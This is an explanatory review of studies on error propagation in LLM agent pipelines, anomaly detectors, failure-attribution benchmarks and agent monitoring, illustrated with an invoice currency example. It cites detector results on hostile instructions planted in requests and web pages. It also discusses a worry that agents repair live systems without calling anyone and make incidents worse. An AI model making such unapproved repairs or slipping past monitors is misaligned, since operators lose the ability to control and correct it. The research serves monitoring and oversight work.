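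When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read files, write files and run code, the models' final scores fell by an average of 6 points. The loss was about 3 points for GPT 5.4 and 9 for GPT 4.1. Tools let a model change one line of a file without rewriting the rest, but these models often rewrote whole files anyway, and using the tools meant they had to process two to five times as much text. The researchers describe their tool setup as basic, and they left out tasks that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that tools prevent corruption, but it doesn't show that they generally cause it.

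The 25% figure may not hold for models newer than those in the study, the latest of which dates from March 2026. The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months before that. The figure also doesn't show how much results differed between kinds of work. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models made almost no lasting errors, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a score of 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields.

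Each edit in the Microsoft study began in a fresh session, so an error could reach later steps only through the document. An agent that works in one long session also takes its own earlier answers as input. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether earlier wrong answers make further errors more likely.

In their task, the model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total, which takes no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of the seven in the basic test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its 100 runs.

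Constant accuracy would lead to much longer error-free runs. Under the series formula pⁿ, the chance of a perfect run falls to one half after H steps, where

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. But accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues considered two possible causes, the growing amount of text and the mistakes in it.

To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, made a chosen share of those wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest update, so they didn't mark an answer wrong just because it carried forward an earlier error. For example, if the true total was 40 but the history showed 35, and the next word was worth 10, then 45 counted as correct.

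Both explanations were partly right. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 even with an error-free history. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They explain that a model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and after a series of mistakes, another mistake is a likely continuation.

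When the Qwen3 models used reasoning mode, however, which produces intermediate working before each answer, they were about as accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all right. The researchers suggest this is because the models' training rewards correct results and because the software removes the working from earlier turns. They also noticed that the working didn't refer back to earlier answers. The equivalent in the invoice workflow would be to go back to the original page instead of relying on the extracted record.

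Deleting old turns from the history also helped models without reasoning, while telling them to check their answers helped only partly. If a team corrects a wrong currency in the database but lets the agent continue in the same session, the history still contains the mistake, so restarting from a checkpoint with a clean history would be safer, at least for a model prone to self-conditioning.

All the models in Sinha and colleagues' paper came out before 2026, and the test that found no effect from earlier errors used only Qwen3. The researchers also measured how many numbers other reasoning models could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning managed no more than six. These results show a large improvement in carrying out long tasks, but not how GPT-5 responds to its own mistakes. The Microsoft study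 tested 2026 models but doesn't settle this either, because every session started afresh.

### Errors passed between agents

When several agents work in sequence, each can repeat, worsen or remove an earlier agent's error. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) counted how often each of these happened when agents revised one another's answers about ten subjects, such as vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, which produced 1,250 answers. Each agent received the original question and everything the earlier agents had written. In these runs, too, the models made the errors themselves.

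The researchers split each answer into single factual claims and gave each answer a "hallucination score" from 0 to 1. The score combines how closely the claims match a set of reference facts, a penalty for known patterns of fabrication, and a language model's judgement, so a score of 0.27 doesn't mean 27% of the claims were false.

Three measures describe how the score changes along the chain: the relative change from one agent to the next, the total change from first to last, and the last score divided by the first. This last ratio would be above 1 if errors had grown. It was 0.84 for two agents and 0.64 for three. With three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

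Jamshidi and colleagues also matched each claim to its closest counterpart in the next agent's answer.

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened, so that it was closer to the facts | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| False and kept | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| False and made worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True, but then distorted or removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
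| Changed in some other way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Agents corrected errors much more often than they amplified them, but some of the improvement came from saying less. In the three-agent chains, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, while the hallucination score improved. Cutting a doubtful sentence may be acceptable in a general summary of black holes, but an agent that deletes a doubtful currency from an invoice hasn't corrected anything, and the next piece of software may fill in US dollars by default.

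The main results also do not separate the effect of an agent's position from the effect of its model. The averages for each model exactly match the averages for each position, so GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The score could have fallen because later agents corrected earlier ones, or because LLaMA-3-70B writes answers that get lower (better) scores.

A separate test of all six possible orders provides some further evidence. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first in the main runs, but 0.33 to 0.34 when it went last, so reading other models' answers seems to have helped. Small differences between orders mean little, because the original order's score differed more between this test (0.263) and the main runs (0.272) than the two best orders differed from each other. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe tests with planted errors and with chains of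 five and seven agents, but report no results for them. Of their three models, only GPT-5.3 is from 2026.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under a central coordinator. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement of agents, with 20 to 100 tasks in each. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the tasks included financial analysis, office work, web research and software repair. Every arrangement had roughly the same token budget, and the researchers did not plant any errors.

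In the independent arrangement, several agents work alone and the software joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised one, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. In the decentralised one, agents debate with one another, and the hybrid combines a coordinator with some direct contact between agents. The failure ratios below are calculated from the paper's average success rates.

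| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent | Turns per task | Reported error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 44.3 | 5.1 |

According to Kim and colleagues, independent agents failed roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, not 17 times as many. They estimated the 17.2 figure from the tokens in the traces, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. That is hard to reconcile with the independent arrangement, because its agents exchange no messages and the paper records no coordination failures for them. In the paper's regression, the measure had no significant effect on success after the researchers accounted for the other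 features of each arrangement. The 17.2 figure is therefore a poor basis for estimating how far a fault will spread in a company's workflow.

The type of task mattered much more than the averages suggest. With a coordinator, success on financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research regulation, company filings and operations separately. Success fell from 56.8% to 28.2% on a Minecraft planning task, where each action depends on the one before. The agents used up their budget on messages about steps that a single agent could carry out. The invoice workflow is also a strict sequence, so adding a coordinator to discuss every step could make it worse, but a single check at the payment step wouldn't have that problem.

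The main tests in Kim and colleagues' paper used models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025 or earlier. The revised version also checks the paper's predictions against newer models on one set of web research tasks. Those predictions were about success rates, so the check doesn't update the amplification figures.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) tested a simpler fault on a newer but small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The agents post their findings to a shared store and don't have to wait for one another. When the researchers added an agent that returned only error messages, the group did about as well as before. With seven healthy agents, it scored 19.4% with or without the faulty one.

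This is good evidence that a workflow can be designed to keep working when an agent visibly fails. But the failed agent posted nothing, so the others had nothing false to read. An agent that posted believable mistakes would be a harder test, because the store keeps whatever agents put in it.

### When a second agent corrects an error

A second agent can correct the first agent's error only if some part of the workflow compares the first agent's work with something else. The independent agents in Kim and colleagues' study had no such comparison and made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent. Systems in which agents checked one another's work, or a coordinator checked it, made 22.7% fewer on average, though the benefit varied with the type of error.

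| Type of error | Baseline | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Numbers more than 5% off | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Missing context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |

Checking helped least with wrong numbers, a category that includes unit conversion errors, which are similar to the misread currency. A checker can see a contradiction in the text itself, and a coordinator that has the earlier messages can spot a missing fact. But a wrong number can look normal, and a checker may have to redo the calculation from the source to find it.

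Access to the source probably explains much of the difference between experiments. The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* could correct one another from what they had learned in training, because their subjects were widely documented. Average hallucination scores were lowest for photosynthesis and DNA, at about 0.27, and highest for black holes, at 0.49. An agent that checks an invoice can't rely on general knowledge. It might guess from the Toronto address that the supplier bills in Canadian dollars, but it needs the page or the order to be sure. The experiments behind REPA also suggest that access to the source matters, since agents with a clean copy of the evidence limited the damage from an error.

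Whether an error spreads also depends on how it enters. Xie and colleagues put their false claim into the first agent's standing instructions, and it often spread to the whole group. In *Hallucination Cascade*, mistakes appeared in a draft that the next agent was meant to revise, and that agent corrected or weakened about half of the matched claims. Agents are probably more willing to change a draft than to contradict an instruction, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. If so, the next agent might check an extracted field more carefully when it is marked "unverified" than when it is passed on as fact. A company could test this cheaply by planting errors.

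People often advise using a different model as the checker, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Hallucination Cascade*, where lower scores are better, a single agent scored 0.418 and a model that revised its own draft scored 0.371. GPT-5.3 scored 0.33 to 0.34 when it revised the work of two other models. Comparing the two kinds of revision is fair only if the self-revising model was also GPT-5.3, which the single agent's score suggests.

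However, when Kim and colleagues tested 13 groups of mixed stronger and weaker models on web research, the centralised groups scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up entirely of the stronger model, and the decentralised ones scored only 2 points higher. Centralised groups also did better with strong workers and a weak coordinator than with weak workers and a strong coordinator. A company that can afford only one strong model might therefore do better to have it read the invoices than check them. But these tests measured completed tasks, and a checker that rarely improves the average result could still be worth having if it stops a few large mistaken payments.

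Disagreement between agents may be useful to a monitor even when the agents can't resolve it. In Kim and colleagues' traces, contradictory text made up a median of 2.3% of what agents wrote in successful runs and 8.1% in failed ones. The two groups may overlap a great deal, so a monitor might not be able to use this difference to identify individual failed runs.

### How the experiments differ from live work

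The tasks are small compared with many real jobs. An agent might make twenty ledger edits in a morning, and the trials in Kim and colleagues' study averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning. Sinha and colleagues say that success at running sums is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, because real agents choose between many possible actions and often have more than one correct plan. They also report finding self-conditioning in three more realistic agent benchmarks, which makes the effect less likely to be specific to arithmetic.

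When researchers plant an error, they can compare runs with and without it to learn what it caused, which is harder to do with a natural error. But the planted error may be unlike anything the agent would produce. Sinha and colleagues filled up to 100% of the history with wrong answers. An agent that misreads one Canadian invoice in 200 would have far fewer errors in its history, and their effect on it could be too small to notice.

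Natural errors are more realistic, but they make it difficult to tell whether one error caused another. If a document in the Microsoft study loses 15 points in the third round and 20 in the seventh, the first loss may have led to the second, or the document may simply have been hard to edit. The study measures how much damage accumulates, which matters to customers, but it can't show how much damage a monitor would have prevented by catching the first error. A company needs that estimate to decide where to put a monitor.

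None of these experiments includes an accounts clerk, a bank or a twenty-year-old accounting program, any of which could stop an error that the agents missed or make it worse. A clerk might remember that this supplier is Canadian, and the bank might query an unusual payment. But the program might drop the currency field when it imports a file, or the clerk might approve the payment because the screen shows "match found". The experiments also have no payments to reverse, so an error corrected in the last step counts as harmless.

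A company can close part of this gap by using the Microsoft method. It could have its agents split and merge a copy of its own ledger ten times with their usual tools, then compare the result with the original. Since no one needs to prepare correct answers, the company could repeat the test whenever a vendor changes the model. The test would cover only reversible edits, which excludes reading an invoice. To test that step, the company would still need real invoices whose details somebody has checked by hand.

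## Tests of automated monitors and of tools that locate the faulty step

Detecting that a run has gone wrong is a different task from failure attribution, which means finding the step that caused the failure. Researchers test detectors on a mixture of sound and faulty runs, but they test attribution tools mostly on runs that they already know to have failed. A good attribution score therefore doesn't mean that a tool would notice a silent failure.

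### A detector that learns from sound runs

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LumiMAS*, describe a detector that learns what an application's normal runs look like and flags runs that differ. It works in four stages:

1. Logging. The software records when the application and each agent start and finish, and every model call and tool call in between. It stores numbers, such as duration and token count, and the text that the model wrote.
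2. Learning. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, trains on sound runs only, so it becomes good at rebuilding those.
3. Scoring. The network rebuilds each new run, and the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version is the anomaly score. A score above a threshold raises an alert.
4. Explaining. One language-model agent names the type of fault or dismisses the alert, and another names the agent that introduced the fault.

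Suppose the software scales its measurements so that a typical run has a duration of 1 and a token count of 1. If it outputs 1 and 1.4 for a run with a duration of 1 and a token count of 3, that run's score is ((1 − 1)² + (3 − 1.4)²) / 2 = 1.28. A typical run would score close to zero.

One version of the detector uses the numbers, another uses the text, and a third uses both. The researchers trained them on more than 2,000 fault-free runs of each application and tested them on 200 runs, half of them faulty. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in the main tests, and the model judge used for comparison ran on GPT-4o.

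| Fault | Combined detector: faulty runs caught | Combined detector: sound runs flagged | Model judge: faulty runs caught | Model judge: sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Hostile instructions in the user's request | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Hostile instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| False entries in a database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

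Overall, the combined detector classified 75% of runs correctly, compared with about 71% for the judge when averaged the same way. The detector's lead is small and depends heavily on the mix of faults.

The web-page attack lured an agent into following one link after another, which made the run longer and easy to recognise. The false database entries are closer to the misread invoice, because the agents worked normally on wrong information. In the runs with false entries, the combined detector was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. The text-only version was right 72% of the time, but it might still miss the invoice error, because "USD" isn't unusual text on an invoice record.

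The result for invented facts probably overstates how well the method would work on other applications. Solomon and colleagues built that application specially, with agents designed to show how a hallucination changes measurements such as running time. They also used a second set of 200 runs, half of them faulty, to help set each threshold. A company copying the method would need about 100 known failures of the kind it wanted to detect.

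The detector took 0.057 seconds per decision on average, while the fastest approaches based on language models took 8.4 seconds. These times cover only scoring a log, whereas detection delay also includes the time between the fault and the scoring.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. The combined detector flagged 26.7% of sound runs on average. In the earlier example, where one run in 1,000 is faulty, it would produce about 26,700 false alarms a day and 77 real ones. The explaining agent reduced false alarms by roughly 60%, which would still leave more than 10,000 a day.

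Training takes a little over an hour on an ordinary processor, and the researchers recommend repeating it after some changes, such as replacing a tool. Collecting failure-free runs is harder. A company with 2,000 Canadian invoices a month would need a month of data, and if its agent misreads one in 200, about ten silent failures would enter the training set as examples of normal work.

Fixed rules, by contrast, can miss many faults. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a set of rules that used no model on tool calls by agents that extract data from datasheets. The rules agreed with a person's blind labels in 24 of 27 cases and flagged nothing the person considered clean, but they caught only three of the six faulty cases. With so few cases, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 13%.

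### Types of failure

Annotators need shared names for failures before they can count them. MAST, a taxonomy that Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, provides 14, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports came from more than 1,600 traces. They fall into three groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Specification issues | An agent ignores a requirement, steps outside its role, repeats a step or loses the earlier conversation |
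| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information, ignores a colleague's input or drifts away from the task |
| Verification and termination | A run stops too early, or a check is incomplete or wrong |

The matching step in the invoice run compared amounts but not currencies, which is an example of incomplete verification. Solomon and colleagues say their detector doesn't model such failures explicitly, though some might show up indirectly in token counts or running times.

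The name given to a failure also affects how people try to fix it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* takes MAST as evidence that poor coordination and design do as much harm as errors by a single model. If so, replacing the model would leave many failures in place. However, MAST labels whole runs, as In, Kim and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), so it can't be used to test whether a tool finds the faulty step.

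### The decisive step

The usual definition of that step comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake by agent i at step t, correct it, leave the earlier steps alone and let the later ones adjust. Then

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0

and Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise. A mistake with Δ = 1 is decisive. If a run has several, the earliest counts as the decisive step.

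In the invoice run, either reading the currency correctly at step one or comparing the currencies at step two would have prevented the overpayment. Both mistakes are decisive, but under the definition, the faulty step is step one because it came first.

Agent accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a tool names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact decisive step. Agent accuracy is usually higher, because a run has fewer agents than steps.

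Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems, which had tried to answer questions that required work such as web research. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the runs, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. The researchers then tried three ways of using a language model for the job:

- All at once: the model receives the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
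- Step by step: the model receives one more step at a time and stops at the first one it classes as a mistake.
- Binary search: the model chooses the half of the trace that contains the mistake, then half of that half, until one step remains. A 64-step trace takes six choices.

The table gives the original results for GPT-4o without the correct answer to the question, which it usually wouldn't have in live use. The short runs had at most ten steps and the long ones up to 130.

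| Method | Agent accuracy, short runs | Step accuracy, short runs | Agent accuracy, long runs | Step accuracy, long runs | Tokens, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% | None |
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% | 34,659 |

On short runs, all three methods identified the faulty step less often than random guessing. Their step accuracy was close to zero on the longest runs, which had 93 steps or more.

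One problem with the step-by-step method is that every sound step it checks is another chance for a false alarm. If the model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it has only a 23% chance of reaching a mistake at step 30 without stopping too soon (0.95²⁹). The all-at-once method avoids that problem, but the model then has to pick one step out of a long text.

Zhang and colleagues found two uses for these inaccurate answers. On long runs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the labelled step 43% of the time, which would narrow a person's search. All three methods also correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall in the hand-built system. A team could use that result to decide which agent to improve, even though it couldn't trust the diagnosis of any one run.

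Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Who&When with direct prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on short runs, at 52%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on long runs, at 39%. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of long runs. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 28 long runs, so Opus 4.8 probably got 11 right, and a 95% interval for its step accuracy would run from roughly 24% to 58%. These results are enough to conclude that scores have improved since 2025, but not to tell which of these models is best.

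In the same study, Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model that answers poorly lacks the necessary information. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a small model, Qwen 7B. The classifier found the faulty step in 48% of short runs, compared with 11% to 14% when the same model was prompted. They conclude that the model encodes more about the failure than it expresses in its answer. But the classifier was trained on labelled runs from the same dataset, so it may instead have learned patterns in the data, such as where mistakes tend to occur. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a 7B Qwen model that read the whole trace did no better than a rule based on position alone, for either short or long runs.

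### When planted errors are too easy to find

Expert labels are slow to produce, so the builders of Who&When Pro, a larger successor, plant the errors themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), they take a successful run, insert one error and keep the result only if the run then fails. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. The labels also have a causal basis, since the same run succeeded without the error.

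A planted error can stand out in ways that a natural one doesn't. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a classifier that saw only one step's reasoning at a time found the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the agent systems. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of the runs from one of those systems. A tool could therefore score well by learning what planted errors look like, without tracing what caused the failure.

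A tool can also get some answers right from a step's position alone. According to *RecordRoute* (2026), always naming the first step is right 34.8% of the time on Who&When Pro and 5.5% of the time on TraceElephant, a collection of natural failures.

### Auditing the handoffs

A step that contains a wrong value may have introduced the error or copied it from an earlier step. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) starts from this difficulty, which the invoice run also illustrates. In one of its examples, a program correctly finds that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. A graph of which steps used which earlier results would show that the agent used the program's result, but not that the agent had misread it.

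BLADE therefore works in three stages, using a model called Jev that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers:

1. For each step, Jev estimates which earlier step it depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. BLADE keeps links with a probability of at least 0.3.
2. For each step, BLADE selects at most two likely sources, and Jev classifies how the step used them. The possible labels include faithful use, misinterpretation, unverified adoption, passing on an existing error and repairing one.
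3. Jev receives the whole trace with these findings and chooses the decisive step. It may choose a step that the audit didn't flag.

Guo and colleagues removed records that revealed the planted errors, then tested this on 1,228 failed runs without giving Jev the correct answers. In 636 of the 811 Pro runs from one system, the planted step was the only one whose text differed from the system's own log of instructions.

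| Runs | Errors | Step accuracy, all at once | With dependency links only | Full BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, long | Natural | 24.1% | 27.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, short | Natural | 50.0% | 51.6% | 54.0% |
| Pro, Magentic-One | Planted | 78.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| Pro, DyLAN | Planted | 52.6% | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| Pro, MetaGPT | Planted | 54.3% | Not reported | 65.4% |

The dependency links alone helped a little on three sets and hurt slightly on one. Also auditing how each step used its sources added another 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. BLADE examined only 13% to 23% as many handoffs as an exhaustive audit, yet did at least as well on three of the four sets.

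The gain on long natural failures is about four runs out of 58, and plain binary search did as well as BLADE on them. The audit findings were also much less informative on natural failures. In the planted Magentic-One runs, 59.5% of the decisions the audit marked as a breach were the decisive step, compared with 9.8% of the other decisions. On Who&When, the figures were 11.9% and 5.2%.

All eight methods ran on Jev, so the comparison is fairer to their strategies than to the original tools. ErrorProbe, for example, normally runs tools to verify its hypotheses, but here it could only read the trace.

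### Fuller traces and replays

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, argue that Who&When leaves out information a developer would normally have. Its traces contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages the agent received. They judge that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause of the failure from the trace.

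The TraceElephant dataset holds 220 natural failures, with inputs, outputs, settings and software that can run each task again. The best method tested for reading its traces used an agent that could look up parts of a trace as needed. Given the correct answer to the task, the agent found the decisive step in 30% of runs from full traces, but in only 17% when the inputs and settings were missing. The drop matters for any company that uses OpenTelemetry's defaults, which leave out message contents.

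A tool can test a suspected faulty step directly with a replay, in which it restarts the run from that step with a change and checks whether the outcome improves. This is close to the definition of Δ. In TraceElephant, replays raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. When the tool did not have the correct answer, accuracy rose only from 26.1% to 27.6%, perhaps because it is harder to tell whether a replay succeeded.

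A replay may succeed by luck, as may a rerun after a rollback. Running several replays with the change and several without it would separate the effect of the change from luck, but would cost several times as much. Replaying a run that makes payments also requires a simulated bank, because otherwise the replay will send real money.

Training a tool on labelled failures also brings a modest gain. In *RecordRoute*, a trained method reached 27.1% step accuracy on TraceElephant, compared with 23.9% for an untrained Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

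### When experts name different steps

In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues choose the decisive step by a different rule from the one Zhang and colleagues use in Who&When. If a later agent is explicitly responsible for catching an error and misses it, they select the step where it does so, because the run could still have recovered until then. If the company's matching step was supposed to check currencies, TraceElephant's rule would select that step, which is step two of the invoice run, and Who&When's would select step one. A tool that named the matching step would be correct only under TraceElephant's rule.

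Chen's annotators didn't always agree, even with a single written rule. Their first labels had a reliability score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In and colleagues gave their annotators no rule about what a correct run should look like. Three experts independently reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an agent that began by writing code.

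Each expert could mark many steps, so three experts might agree on the worst mistake in a run while marking different minor ones. These figures therefore don't mean that experts disagreed about the main cause in 56% of runs. Some of the marks made by only one expert may also be annotation errors. In and colleagues kept them all, whereas the Who&When and TraceElephant teams discussed uncertain cases until they agreed.

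Still, the disagreement limits what step accuracy can measure. If half of all failures have two equally defensible causes, and the label records one of them at random, a tool that always names a defensible step will score only 75%. *DeFA* (2026), which tests another dependency-based method, notes that even Who&When Pro has some runs with several acceptable answers. A low score may therefore reflect reasonable diagnoses that differ from the label as well as bad ones.

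In and colleagues' benchmark, MP-Bench, scores a ranking of steps instead of a single answer. Steps that more experts marked are worth more, and a step loses value the lower a tool ranks it. In its simplest form, the score is

DCG = Σ (share of experts who marked the step) / log₂(rank + 1)

divided by the highest total that any ranking could reach. Suppose all three experts blame the reading of the invoice, two blame the matching and one blames the payment. A tool that ranks matching first, reading second and payment third gets 0.67 + 0.63 + 0.17 = 1.46. The ideal order would get 1.59, so the tool scores 0.92. Under ordinary step accuracy, its first choice would have scored zero.

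Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long runs and 0.79 on short ones under a version of the formula that gives extra weight to steps on which experts agree, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that the belief that models are bad at attribution comes from earlier benchmarks, not from a lack of ability in the models. That seems too strong. A score of 0.44, though well above chance, leaves a lot of room for improvement, and Sonnet 4.5 is a newer model than the GPT-4o used in the first Who&When tests. It seems fairer to say that the old scores understated how useful the tools were to a person willing to inspect several suspected steps.

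### Agents as monitors

Software engineers disagree about whether agents should watch live systems. Congdon (2026), in *Agentic Monitoring*, argues that they should. He cites an Anthropic team that assigned an instance of its Claude model to each component of a system, with access to the logs. The team reported that these agents detected "subtle and novel issues" that ordinary alerts missed. Congdon reasons that agents can follow every suspicious log line around the clock, while people have time to investigate only the most prominent ones. He has also built a prototype that checks for problems after software updates, and reports that it detected faults in systems he knew nothing about. Neither he nor the Anthropic passage gives the number of faults caught, faults missed or false alarms.

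Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, responds to a proposal by another engineer, Boris Tane, to let agents repair systems and call a person only when they can't cope. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but he worries about the rare, complicated incident in which the agents don't call anyone, try to repair the system and make it worse. People would then have to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents are still making them.

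The two positions are compatible, since Congdon mostly wants agents to monitor systems and Hochstein worries about what happens when agents act. Both are writing about ordinary software services. Using an agent to monitor other agents adds another problem, because the monitor may make the same mistakes as the agents it monitors.

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) had the agents in a run investigate its failure themselves. Each agent reviewed its own part and then voted privately on which component was at fault. This method was more accurate than a single outside model acting as judge in all nine combinations of model and test set, by up to 50 percentage points. When the agents read one another's reviews before voting, they tended to blame the same component, often the wrong one. Letting them question one another didn't recover the lost accuracy, and it cost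 more.

As with layered monitors, a vote gains little from extra agents that make the same errors. Using different models helps to reduce this overlap. In and colleagues found that different models disagreed about faulty steps more than repeated samples from one model did. On long runs, one answer each from GPT-4.1, GPT-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.50, while three answers from Sonnet alone scored 0.44. Both experiments tested locating faults in runs that had already failed, so a company that wants to detect failures should make its own comparison. It could plant the same faults in runs by two different models and check whether a judge misses more of them when it shares a model with the agent. In Solomon and colleagues' tests, the judge caught only 21% of the runs with invented facts, but judge and agents both ran on OpenAI models, so the low rate could reflect either shared gaps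 in knowledge or a generally weak judge.

The attribution scores give some support to Hochstein's worry. An agent has to find the cause of a failure before it can repair the system, and the best recent model in Zheng and colleagues' tests named the wrong step in about six of every ten long runs. Some of those answers would have been close enough to help, and a failed research task differs from a server outage. Still, it seems sensible to let agents investigate freely but limit how many repairs they may attempt before a person has to approve the next one. A single control that withdraws the agents' permission to act would deal with cases where people find themselves working against them.

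The judge in Solomon and colleagues' tests used about 2,200 to 6,600 tokens per run, depending on the application. At 100,000 runs a day and an assumed price of 2 dollars per million tokens, that would cost roughly 450 to 1,300 dollars a day. The judge also flagged about 40% of sound runs on average. Reviewing those false alarms would cost about 168,000 dollars a day, at five minutes per alert and 50 dollars an hour. A newer judge should do better, but even a false-positive rate of 1% would require about 4,200 dollars of review a day. A company should therefore usually pay more for a judge that raises fewer false alarms.

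Attribution is cheaper because it applies only to failed runs. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE's model calls cost about $1.90 in total for all 1,228 runs. By comparison, the experts who labelled MP-Bench needed about 31 minutes for each long run.

Congdon found that an agent works better writing a monitoring plan than watching constantly. In his prototype, one agent reads the service's code and writes the plan, ordinary software carries it out, and another agent investigates whatever the software flags. He reports much lower token use but gives no figures. Suppose a judge reads all 100,000 runs each day and uses 5,000 tokens on each, for a total of 500 million. If the agents instead use 1 million tokens a day on the plan and 50,000 on each of 200 alerts, the total is 11 million, about 2% as much.

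The saving comes from the agent not reading most of the runs, so it can't notice a subtle problem in them that its plan didn't cover. For the invoices, a good plan would compare the currency on the page with the currency in the record, and the fixed software would then catch the misread dollars on every run. If the plan compared only amounts, as the matching step did, no agent would open the trace.

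## Studies of people who supervise agents

The earlier alert calculations were based on reviewers recognising 80% or 95% of the real faults they look at. In experiments with people who supervise agents, the share was mostly between 40% and 75%, and in the largest study it was under 14%. Most of these experiments were small and took place in artificial settings. Surveys and usage records describe what people do in real work, but they don't measure how much people miss.

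### How teams describe their oversight

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked people who build agents how they keep the agents reliable. The paper, which first appeared in December 2025, draws on 306 survey responses and 20 interviews with teams, collected between April and November 2025. Its main percentages cover only the 86 surveyed systems in production or in a pilot, and some are based on fewer answers because every question was optional.

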